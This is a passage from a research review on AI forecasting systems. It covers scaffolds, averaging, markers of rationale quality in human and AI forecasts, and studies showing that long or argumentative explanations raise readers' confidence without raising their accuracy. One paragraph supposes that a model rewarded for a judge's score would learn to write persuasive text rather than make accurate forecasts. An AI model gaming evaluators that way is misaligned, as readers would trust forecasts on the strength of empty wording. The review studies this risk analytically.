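| Constant base rate | – | 66.9 | 0.109 |
| Market price repeated | – | 81.5 | 0.034 |

Averaged over both halves, removing the belief state lowers the score by 3.0 points and removing search lowers it by 4.6, so Murphy describes the belief state as almost as important as search. This is some of the best evidence that structured analysis improves forecasts, because the version without the belief state used the same model and search tool but only accumulated what it found.

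The results differed greatly between the two halves, which the average does not show. On market questions, removing search raised the Brier score by 0.046, and removing the belief state raised it by 0.012. Without search, the system was only about 10% better than a constant base rate.

The belief state's larger effect on data questions is also doubtful. In Murphy's comparison of averaging methods, what seems to be the same full system again scores 77.1 on market questions but only 58.6 on data questions, almost the same as the version without a belief state. One possible reason is that some versions lacked the statistical formula that the system normally uses, instead of the language model, to answer temperature questions. If so, part of the 3.6-point loss did not come from removing the belief state. The 2.5-point loss on market questions is a safer estimate and is statistically significant.

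Even that loss doesn't show which part of the form matters. Writing down open questions may help the model search better and find more facts. Keeping a running probability may also help, as may replacing pages of search results with a short summary. Extra thinking made no difference, so the form probably does something other than make the model reason for longer.

Sending all the searches at once did not significantly worsen forecasts on market questions. The whole loss came from data questions, where the model must fetch and read a series of numbers.

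Murphy also compares the full system with base rates for particular types of question, which most evaluations do not do. Share prices, for example, had risen in 58% of past ForecastBench questions about them. On data questions, forecasting the past rate for each type scored 58.3, while the full system scored 61.8 and had a Brier score about 16% lower. But when Murphy gave these rates to Gemini without search or tools, Gemini's score on data questions fell from 59.8 to 51.9. It would have done much better by copying the rates, so giving a model a base rate is not enough if the model then adjusts it badly.

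The recalibrated system scored 85.2 on market questions when its prompt included market prices and base rates, significantly better than the price alone. All of these tests used past questions. According to an audit, about 1.5% of the search results the model saw contained later information, which may slightly inflate the measured benefit of search.

### Scaffolds in live tournaments

Metaculus's tournaments compare whole systems on questions about the future. In the second quarter of 2025, an in-house bot using OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96. These in-house bots do one search, run one simple prompt five times and combine the answers. Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold around it.

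Scaffolds have mattered more since most competitors adopted frontier models. Metaculus reports that in fall 2025 the top five bots with scaffolds beat a baseline without one by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that typically means giving the actual outcome a probability about 5–12% higher. Metaculus equates this lead with about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's simple bots reached the top ten.

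The figure of 5 to 11 points is probably a little high, because choosing the top five after the results are known favours lucky bots. It also includes the effect of everything in the scaffold, only some of which is analysis. The spring winner's bot, for instance, runs several research tools in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, checks its forecasts against the platform's rules and averages several runs.

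### What the bot makers' surveys can show

Metaculus's fall 2025 survey of bot makers, announced by grace_mclain (2026) in *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, included 29 respondents who had won prizes. Among these winners, calculating explicit base rates had a correlation of 0.38 with score. Metaculus reports that 40% of the top 15 winners did so, compared with 7% of the lower half.

The correlation disappeared in the next survey.

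| Feature | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 makes the final forecast | 0.42 |
| Explicit base rates | 0.02 |
| Model criticises its own forecast | −0.07 |
| Scenario analysis | −0.10 |
| More effort on reasoning than on research | −0.26 |

With only about 40 bots, not even the correlation for GPT-5.4 was significant after correction. In fall, setting upper and lower limits on forecasts had looked even better than base rates, with a correlation of 0.48 among winners, but that correlation also dropped to about zero (−0.03).

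Such surveys can suggest what to test, but they can't show what caused a good score. A team with more money may use a better model, buy more research and also calculate base rates, and the base rates would then correlate with success even if they didn't improve the forecasts. Metaculus also warns that prize winners had to answer the survey while others could choose whether to, and that a useful technique will look useless if many people implement it badly.

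Bot makers disagree about technique in accounts that Metaculus published anonymously. One said the biggest improvement came from fixing an empirical base rate before the model saw any news and limiting how far the model could move from it. Another came 20th in fall with a simple bot, added several features and dropped to about 63rd. A third began with 13 roles, including a proponent and an opponent, and found that two models did about as well for less money. Most of these makers didn't run controlled tests, so they may be wrong about which changes helped or hurt.

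### Exchanging arguments or averaging numbers

If a rationale contains useful analysis, other models should forecast better after reading it. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast separately, read all three forecasts and rationales, and then revised their own. Comparing the group's median forecast before and after the exchange separates the exchange's effect from that of averaging, but can't show whether the rationales helped, because the models also saw each other's forecasts. A model that gives a probability of 0.6 and sees two others at 0.2 may move towards them without using their rationales.

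*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) includes the control needed to isolate the effect of arguments, a condition in which models see each other's answers but do not discuss them. If forecasts are more accurate with discussion than in that condition, the arguments have added something. The study also notes that discussion could reduce accuracy by leading models to herd towards a shared error.

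Evidence from other systems is mixed on whether reading rationales beats averaging. Murphy briefly tried giving the reasoning from all five runs to another model, which could also search, but this did worse than a simple average. One bot maker tried something similar with Claude Opus and found it no more reliable than the median. Yuan and colleagues' trained corrector benefited from reading rationales, but its lead over an average of ten forecasts was not significant.

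Averaging is hard to beat because it improves the score automatically. For K forecasts of the same event, with average p̄,

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pₖ − o)² − average of (pₖ − p̄)²

The average forecast therefore scores better than a typical single forecast by exactly the variance of the individual forecasts. In the WorldAtlas example, the forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so averaging improved the score by about 0.04, even though it reduced the influence of the one run that found the decisive fact.

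On Murphy's market questions, using five runs instead of one lowered the Brier score by about 0.009, an effect roughly 70% as large as the belief state's. Most of the gain came from having several runs, since log-odds averaging was not significantly better than ordinary averaging. Shrinkage added nothing on ForecastBench, where tuning set α to 1, although the paper's abstract lists it among the significant gains. Adding forecasts from weaker models made the average worse. Metaculus found a similar limit. Teams of two to ten top bots did a little better than the best bot alone, but much larger teams did worse.

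Recalibration doesn't use the rationale either. It made no significant difference to Murphy's full system on ForecastBench, but it raised the score of the version without search from 65.3 to 68.0 when that version was given prices and base rates. Metaculus reports that recalibrating bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The best single-idea prompts appeared to achieve about the same improvement.

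Murphy also tested the system on 113 Metaculus questions, where averaging and recalibration mattered more. A single run scored 0.160, an average of five runs scored about 0.150, and the recalibrated average scored 0.136. Removing the belief state from the recalibrated system worsened its score to 0.146, a smaller change than that from averaging and recalibration together. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the 0.136 score is 0.10 to 0.18, so the sizes of these gains are rough.

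## Whether a better or longer rationale signals a better forecast

Even if writing a rationale does little to improve a forecast, readers might be able to use it to judge which forecasts to trust. Most of the evidence concerns rationales written by people, because forecasting tournaments have collected tens of thousands of them for questions with known outcomes.

### Sixty markers in human rationales

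In June 2026 Karvetski and colleagues published an analysis of 55,463 human forecasts and their rationales. The forecasts come from the ACE tournament, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its geopolitical questions included whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. Half of these rationales had 35 words or fewer.

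The researchers described sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. GPT-4o read the question, the forecast and the rationale, and scored each pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partial or mixed) or 2 (clear). Scoring the whole collection cost about $400.

They combined the scores with LASSO, a form of regression that gives each pattern a weight and sets the weights of unhelpful patterns to zero. They estimated the weights on four-fifths of the questions, used them to compute composite scores for the rationales in the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. A question's outcome therefore never influenced the weights used to score its own rationales.

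Accuracy for a single forecast is the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's, which adjusts for the difficulty of the question. The crowd is the median of the previous 11 forecasts. The composite's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for season averages, the latter among forecasters with at least ten such rationales in a season. Older text-analysis tools, most of which count types of words, reached 0.06 and 0.39.

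If the scores were normally distributed, the forecast with the higher composite would be more accurate in about 56% of pairs at a correlation of 0.19, and in about 67% at a correlation of 0.51.

### Why the correlation is higher for forecasters

A forecaster's score on one question is mostly noise as a measure of skill. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will still get a bad score one time in ten. Averaging scores over many questions cancels much of this noise.

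Suppose that skill accounts for 4% of the variance in single-forecast accuracy and luck for the other 96%, and that a marker measures skill perfectly. Its correlation with the average accuracy of n forecasts is then

r = √(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96/n))

This gives 0.20 for one forecast and 0.54 for an average of ten. These invented figures are close to the real ones, so a marker can be highly informative about a forecaster and still correlate weakly with single outcomes.

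Other differences also favour the forecaster-level result. Averaging a person's rationales cancels some of GPT-4o's scoring errors, and the forecaster-level measure of accuracy rewards people who update their forecasts. The 0.51 is relevant to a reader choosing between forecasters whose writing they have read many times, but a reader with one rationale should expect something closer to 0.19.

When Karvetski and colleagues estimated the composite's weights on one season and applied them to the next, its correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts averaged 0.16, slightly higher than the 0.13 for the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season. Past accuracy was clearly better at predicting a forecaster's accuracy over the whole next season, with a correlation of 0.70 against the composite's 0.55.

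### Which patterns went with accuracy

The table shows some of the LASSO weights. Each weight is the change in accuracy associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a pattern, holding the other patterns fixed. The two columns use different accuracy scales, so the sizes of the weights can't be compared across a row.

| Pattern | Weight per forecast | Weight per forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast matches the rationale | +0.023 | +0.046 |
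| Calls the outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Considers the time left | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Agrees with a teammate | +0.003 | +0.025 |
| Statistical reasoning | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Causal reasoning | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Looks only at the case itself | 0 | −0.027 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Oversimplifies | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Extreme confidence | −0.019 | 0 |

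Of the 23 patterns in the rationales that correlated clearly with single-forecast accuracy, 21 did so in the direction the researchers had predicted. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when their rationales gave concrete facts, and less accurate when they used vague generalities or relied on gut feeling.

The individual weights are hard to interpret because many patterns overlap. "Extreme confidence" and "inevitable or impossible" describe nearly the same kind of statement, yet their per-forecast weights have opposite signs. Statistical reasoning may still be useful even though its weight is near zero. Looking only at the case itself means ignoring past cases, so the negative weight on that pattern already reflects part of the benefit of using base rates.

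The most important pattern, a match between forecast and rationale, depends on the forecast probability as well as the text. Every prompt gave GPT-4o the forecast, including the six alternatives the researchers tried, so some of the composite's predictive power may come from the probability.

GPT-4o's labels also depend heavily on how many patterns it scores at once. It labeled nearly every forecast as matching its rationale when it scored all sixty patterns together, but it labeled 497 of 500 sampled rationales as clear mismatches with their forecasts when it scored one pattern at a time.

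### Base rates in the rationales of top forecasters

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues had already looked for base rates in tournament rationales in their 2022 study, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. One example question was whether North Korea would launch a medium- or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. To detect such reasoning automatically, the researchers trained a classifier on 200 rationales, half of which used a comparison class. The classifier used words such as "average", "past" and "between" as cues.

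Top forecasters used more comparison classes, wrote more about the past and more often weighed conflicting considerations. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also led people to write rationales with more of these features.

In the ACE data, the classifier's score correlated with a forecaster's accuracy at 0.28, the highest of the older text measures. None of them correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at more than 0.03. Noise in the outcomes explains some of that drop. But a reader who sees one rationale that cites a base rate learns more about the forecaster than about whether that forecast is good.

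### Finding the weakest forecasts

The composite is much better at identifying poor forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts by composite score into nine equal groups. On average, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 Brier points and the third-lowest by 0.04, a difference of 0.09 within the bottom third. The difference was only 0.01 within the middle third and 0.02 within the top third, again with higher-scoring groups more accurate.

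At the forecaster level, the signal extended further up the range. Accuracy improved by 0.24 standard deviations within the bottom third, 0.12 within the middle third and 0.08 within the top third.

A good rationale is therefore mostly evidence that a forecast is not terrible. The researchers also tried keeping only the ten or twenty forecasts with the best-scoring rationales from the first thirty on each question. This did little to improve the median forecast, which already limits the influence of outliers. Selecting forecasters by their average rationale score over a season worked better.

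### What human judges rewarded

In the tournament's last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's rationales from 1 to 5. The scale was defined by how well each rationale applied a checklist of good forecasting habits from the tournament's training. Karvetski and colleagues compared the average ratings with the marker composite on 5,190 rationales.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, per forecast | Correlation with accuracy, per forecaster |
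|---|---|---|
| Marker composite | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Average human rating | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The difference per forecast is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference per forecaster is based on only 141 people and is not statistically significant (p = 0.097).

The ratings were weak largely because raters favored longer rationales. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated with its average rating at 0.62, but with the accuracy of the forecast at −0.03. Length and accuracy were also almost uncorrelated in the full set of 55,463 rationales. Raters did respond to some useful features; for example, they preferred facts to vague generalities and disliked oversimplification. But they gave length the most weight and almost ignored extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast in a matching model of accuracy.

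Forecasters who wrote longer rationales on average were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.24, perhaps because diligent people both research more and write more. But a forecaster's longer rationales do not necessarily accompany their better forecasts.

Raters often disagreed, and the ratings of two people correlated at only 0.33 on average, but this disagreement is unlikely to be why the ratings predicted accuracy so poorly. The typical rationale had about eleven ratings, and by the standard formula an average of eleven such ratings has a reliability of about 0.84, so the raters as a group consistently measured something that had little to do with accuracy.

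The human raters saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability, which is needed to judge whether a forecast matches its rationale. The raters also scored the use of a checklist rather than likely accuracy. So the gap between 0.07 and 0.23 doesn't show that a language model evaluates the same text better than people do.

### A test on newer questions

GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it could have included the outcomes of the tournament's questions. If it did, GPT-4o might have found more bias in the rationales for wrong forecasts, which would inflate the correlations.

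To check for memorised outcomes, Karvetski and colleagues analysed 42,809 rationales from a different experiment, whose questions resolved in summer 2025. Forecasters in that experiment estimated quantities and gave a range instead of a probability. Using the weights from the old tournament, the composite correlated with accuracy at 0.16 per forecast and 0.46 per forecaster. These correlations are only slightly below the original 0.19 and 0.51, so memorised outcomes probably explain little of the original result.

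Human ratings did much better this time, correlating with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.19, slightly but significantly higher than the composite. They also separated better forecasts from worse ones across the whole range. The raters scored how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts, which may be a better question than how well it follows a checklist. They still favoured longer rationales, with a correlation of 0.53 between length and rating. The composite was again the better predictor of each forecaster's overall accuracy, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.33 for human ratings.

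The human evidence on length also covers only short texts. Even the rated tournament rationales averaged 133 words, so the finding that length hardly matters may not hold for the several pages an AI system can produce.

### Reasoning traces from AI models

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to AI-written rationales. It covers 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the models were "thinking" models, trained to reason at length before answering, and the rest were ordinary. The tasks were puzzles, mathematics and knowledge questions, not forecasts.

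GPT-4o noted whether each trace showed nine behaviours, such as self-correction. For each behaviour b, the researchers calculated its lift:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

The table gives the lift in percentage points for traces from text-only models. The last column comes from a smaller test in which one thinking model attempted each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, so the researchers could compare traces for the same problem.

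| Behaviour | Share of traces, thinking models | Share of traces, ordinary models | Lift | Lift on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12 | +27 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1 | +5 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −14 | +1 |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | 66% (mathematics) | 68% (mathematics) | +80 | +31 |

Training for longer reasoning greatly increased the first three behaviours, which make a trace look thoughtful. It hardly changed how often a model's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning, although this match had one of the strongest links to correct answers. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours this training amplifies are not the ones most closely associated with correct answers.

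The last column weakens that conclusion for self-correction. Models correct themselves more often on hard problems, which they also get wrong more often, so the overall figure understates the value of self-correction. When answers to the same problem are compared, the lift from self-correction is nearly as large as the lift from fitting confidence. The conclusion holds up better for hypothesis testing and expressions of doubt.

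The 80-point lift for fitting confidence is also probably too high, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling the traces, which made it easy to label the reasoning behind wrong answers overconfident. But its labels did not simply track whether the answer was correct. Among correct answers it considered lucky guesses, it rated the confidence as fitting the reasoning only 3% of the time.

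In a separate result for models that work with images, traces that mentioned details of the image were no more likely to be correct than traces that didn't (a lift of −3 points). Traces whose statements about the image were accurate had a lift of 61 points. By analogy, a forecasting rationale that cites a base rate may be no better than one that doesn't, unless the base rate is right and fits the question.

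These gains should all be smaller in forecasting. The problems had definite answers, and the models got 96–99% right when the judge found no flaw in the reasoning. A forecaster can reason without a flaw, give an event a 20% chance, and still see it happen.

### AI-written forecasting rationales

A search of the research literature found no study that scores individual AI-written forecasting rationales and correlates those scores with the accuracy of the forecasts they accompany. Some indirect evidence suggests that the rationales contain useful information. For example, Yuan and colleagues' trained corrector improved GPT-5.1's forecasts more when it could read the rationales, though these also contained facts from web searches.

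The closest test compares whole models. Yang and colleagues had each model explain its reasoning on 100 of their prediction-market events. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including the use of evidence and whether the forecast followed from the argument. The table shows these scores beside the models' Brier scores from the full benchmark.

| Model | Average reasoning score | Brier score |
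|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.61 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

Across all eleven models and settings that the judge scored, explanation ratings and Brier scores correlate at −0.87, so models with better-rated explanations tended to have lower (better) Brier scores. Without the three lowest-rated, the correlation weakens to −0.61. More capable models probably write and forecast better, which could produce this pattern even if the quality of a particular explanation were unrelated to the accuracy of its forecast.

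Comparisons between particular models suggest a weaker connection. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored far above GPT-4o for reasoning, but their Brier scores were nearly the same. Raising GPT-5's effort from minimal to high increased its score for combining evidence into an argument from 3.26 to 4.14, but its Brier score improved by only 0.004, within the margin of error of about 0.006. However, the prompts included market prices, which left less room for better reasoning to improve the forecasts.

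Yang and colleagues' comparison is too weak to support their inference that, once models handle sources well, further gains depend mainly on better reasoning. It covers few models, and a language model judged the reasoning.

Two other papers measure related properties of models' reasoning. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to rate whether the reasoning of its time-series forecasting system supports the system's output. A persuasive argument for a wrong forecast would score well on that measure. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses questions from Metaculus and Polymarket to test whether models' reasoning entrenches what they already believed. That test measures how a model revises its beliefs, so a reader can't use it to judge which of two rationales accompanies the better forecast.

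### When models write to satisfy the markers

A marker is informative only if good forecasters show it more often than bad ones. Suppose half of all forecasts are careful, and that 60% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones cite a base rate. A reader who sees a base rate can then be 75% sure that the forecast is careful. If a prompt instead makes every model cite a base rate, the reader can be only 50% sure, because careful and careless forecasts all include one.

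Metaculus's standard prompt already requires the model to state the time left, and the one in *Forecast-Dojo* requires a base rate. Attention to the time left was one of the best markers of an accurate human forecaster, probably because people who check the deadline are careful in other ways too. But when a prompt requires a model to mention the time left, doing so shows only that the model followed instructions.

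The ACE tournament shows that markers can change without a matching change in accuracy. Its organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones and found that the trained group wrote longer rationales (42.5 words on average against 29.0), with more facts and more statistical reasoning. Human raters reward both length and facts, but the two groups were almost equally accurate, at −0.12 and −0.13 standard deviations. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and earlier research on the tournament found that such training improved accuracy.

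Instructions about how to reason can help if the model does the reasoning they describe. In a small experiment, Nyandwi and colleagues told a 4-billion-parameter model to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the right framework and notice missing information. Its accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. Telling it to express doubt at every step lowered accuracy to 80.2%. On a harder set of science questions, neither instruction had a significant effect. Even when such a prompt improves the answers, a reader can't use the phrases it requests to tell good answers from bad ones.

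Training could weaken the markers further. If developers reward a model for a judge's score, the model will learn to write whatever raises that score, and fluent wording is often easier to produce than a more accurate forecast. Rewarding only accuracy would avoid this incentive but would not guarantee informative explanations.

Even without such pressure, the human markers may be of little use on AI text. They work best on the weakest rationales, which tend to be vague, simplistic or based on gut feeling, and current models rarely write that way when asked for an analysis. If most AI rationales would score in the upper two-thirds of the human range, they would fall where the markers were least able to separate more accurate human forecasts from less accurate ones.

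## How rationales change what readers believe

Raters in the ACE tournament favoured long rationales, although length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy. Psychologists found similar effects long before language models existed, and their experiments help explain why a detailed rationale can persuade readers even when the forecast is poor.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Suppose a reader asks an AI adviser whether a finance minister will leave office by June. The adviser describes one way it could happen. It gives the budget talks a 0.3 chance of failing, the prime minister a 0.5 chance of blaming the finance minister if the talks fail, and the finance minister a 0.6 chance of resigning if both happen.

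| Story | Probability |
|---|---|
| The talks fail | 0.30 |
| The talks fail and the prime minister blames the minister | 0.15 |
| The talks fail, the prime minister blames the minister, and the minister resigns | 0.09 |

Each added condition makes the story more vivid and less probable. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

because P(B | A) is at most 1. The minister could also leave because of illness or a scandal. If those routes add 0.03, the chance of leaving for any reason is 0.12, which is higher than the probability of the story.

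The rule applies to guesses about what will happen. News that the talks have already failed is evidence, and it raises the probability of this route from 0.09 to 0.30. Rationales often mix news and guesses in the same paragraph, so readers have to work out which details should raise their estimate.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of them, although it cannot be more probable than the first.

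The researchers changed the first option to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", in case students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When asked which option to bet on for a $10 prize, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error.

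Expertise in the subject did not prevent this error either. In 91% of cases, practising physicians judged a patient more likely to have both a typical symptom of their condition and an unusual one than to have the unusual one.

A causal link between the details makes the error more common. In one question, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the man over 55 was a different man in the survey from the one who had the heart attack.

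Tversky and Kahneman also asked 245 students for forecasts about a flood, and 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, for forecasts about diplomacy and oil. Half of each group saw only the outcome, and the other half saw it together with a possible cause. The estimates are geometric means.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
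|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The professionals thought an invasion followed by a diplomatic break was more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion, as the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out.

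Some of the forecasters who saw only the outcome may not have thought of an invasion. A story that reminds them of a real possibility can justifiably raise their estimate, but they should then rate the outcome alone as at least as likely as the whole story. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people more naturally judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher number raises their estimate of both happening. In the minister example, a reader would be thinking of the 0.6 chance of resignation at the last step, while the whole story has a probability of 0.09.

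### More material and more confidence

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether people become more accurate as they read more about a case. He gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a man's case history in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

Between the first instalment and the last, the readers' average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, when random guessing would have scored 20%. Their overconfidence therefore grew from about 7 points to about 25. The extra pages may have contained little that helped with the questions, but the readers became more confident anyway.

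Thinking through how something could happen has a similar effect. Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. In Koehler's account, people temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it fits the evidence, without considering how well the alternatives fit.

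According to Tešić and Hahn, research has consistently shown that people become more confident in an event when they are given an explanation of it, not only when they produce one themselves. A reader who follows an AI's argument that a minister will resign is probably doing much the same as Koehler's subjects, by assuming while reading that the minister resigns. Language models may have a similar tendency, since PaLM 2's probabilities also rose when Pratt and colleagues asked it for rationales.

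### Longer explanations from AI models

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how the length of an AI-written explanation affects readers' confidence in the answer. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o answered exam or trivia questions and then explained their answers. Each of the 301 participants read 40 of these explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

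For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. The shortest version, typically 9 words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence. The median length was 24 to 34 words for short explanations and 64 to 115 for long ones, depending on the model.

Participants were more confident in the models' answers when they came with short explanations than with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.57 with no explanation and 0.54 with a long one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The models' own internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the questions in the study, so they contained useful information about which answers to trust that the explanations did not convey.

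The models chose each answer before explaining it, so longer explanations could not have made the answers more accurate. Longer explanations could still have helped readers by exposing weak reasons for wrong answers, but they did not.

A few words about uncertainty had a larger effect. Readers were much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but readers' own answers did not become more accurate.

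### Arguments that add no evidence

A forecasting rationale that reports news can give readers good reason to change their minds. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested rationales that contained only arguments. They took 100 common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote one rationale for each answer and one against it. People then gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

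The table averages the results for the two sets of questions in the study.

| Rationale shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| For the answer | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Against the answer | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Both | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Arguments for an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible, and arguments against an answer made correct ones seem much less plausible. People who read any of the three kinds of rationale were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones than people who read none.

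Readers rated correct answers as less plausible when they saw a rationale, even one that supported the answer. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes readers suspect it is less certain. Some of the difference may also be between groups of raters, because the ratings without rationales came from an earlier study. The comparison between arguments for and against an answer is more reliable because the researchers collected both sets of ratings themselves. Changing the direction of the argument moved the average rating by about 0.9 points for both correct and wrong answers.

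These questions were about everyday life, where most adults can rely on their own judgment. Readers may be easier to sway on less familiar topics, such as the stability of a foreign coalition.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They had 27 students each work on up to 16 puzzles, finding the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation.

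| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Readers became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which didn't improve accuracy further. The rise in confidence was small, and some of it may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, because the study had no group that did so without the explanation. A larger study with 100 students confirmed the result for accuracy. Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. There was no significant difference between the groups that saw only the answer and those that saw something more.

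The result was very different for logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
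|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

AI explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points. Students gained 16 of those points by following the AI's correct answers more often and 8 by correcting more of its wrong ones. The explanations did more than make the AI more persuasive, since that alone would have led students to correct fewer of its mistakes. Students who saw the explanations were also the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%.

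Each group had only 20 students, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even with the explanations, the students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

### Whether readers can check the text

Explanations may have helped with one task and not the other because the tasks differed in how easily people could verify the AI's answers. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks make this difficult however good the explanation is. The LSAT result seems to fit. The question contains everything needed to answer it, and readers can catch an explanation that misreads the passage by checking it against the text on the same screen.

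But the visual puzzles were on the screen too, and a reader could have counted the shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that checking a verbal claim against an image takes more mental effort than checking it against text. They also caution that the two studies used different AI models and explanations, so the results can't isolate the cause.

The expert-written explanations are another problem for the theory. They covered the same passages and should have been as easy to check, yet students who read them scored 17 points lower than those who read ChatGPT-5's. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have helped more because the researchers asked it for a sentence or two on each of the four options. If students saw all four comments, they could compare the case for the AI's answer with the case for the other three.

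Fact-checking provides better evidence for checkability. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether difficult claims were true. Some saw only the claim, some saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw an explanation ChatGPT wrote from those passages.

| Shown to readers | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
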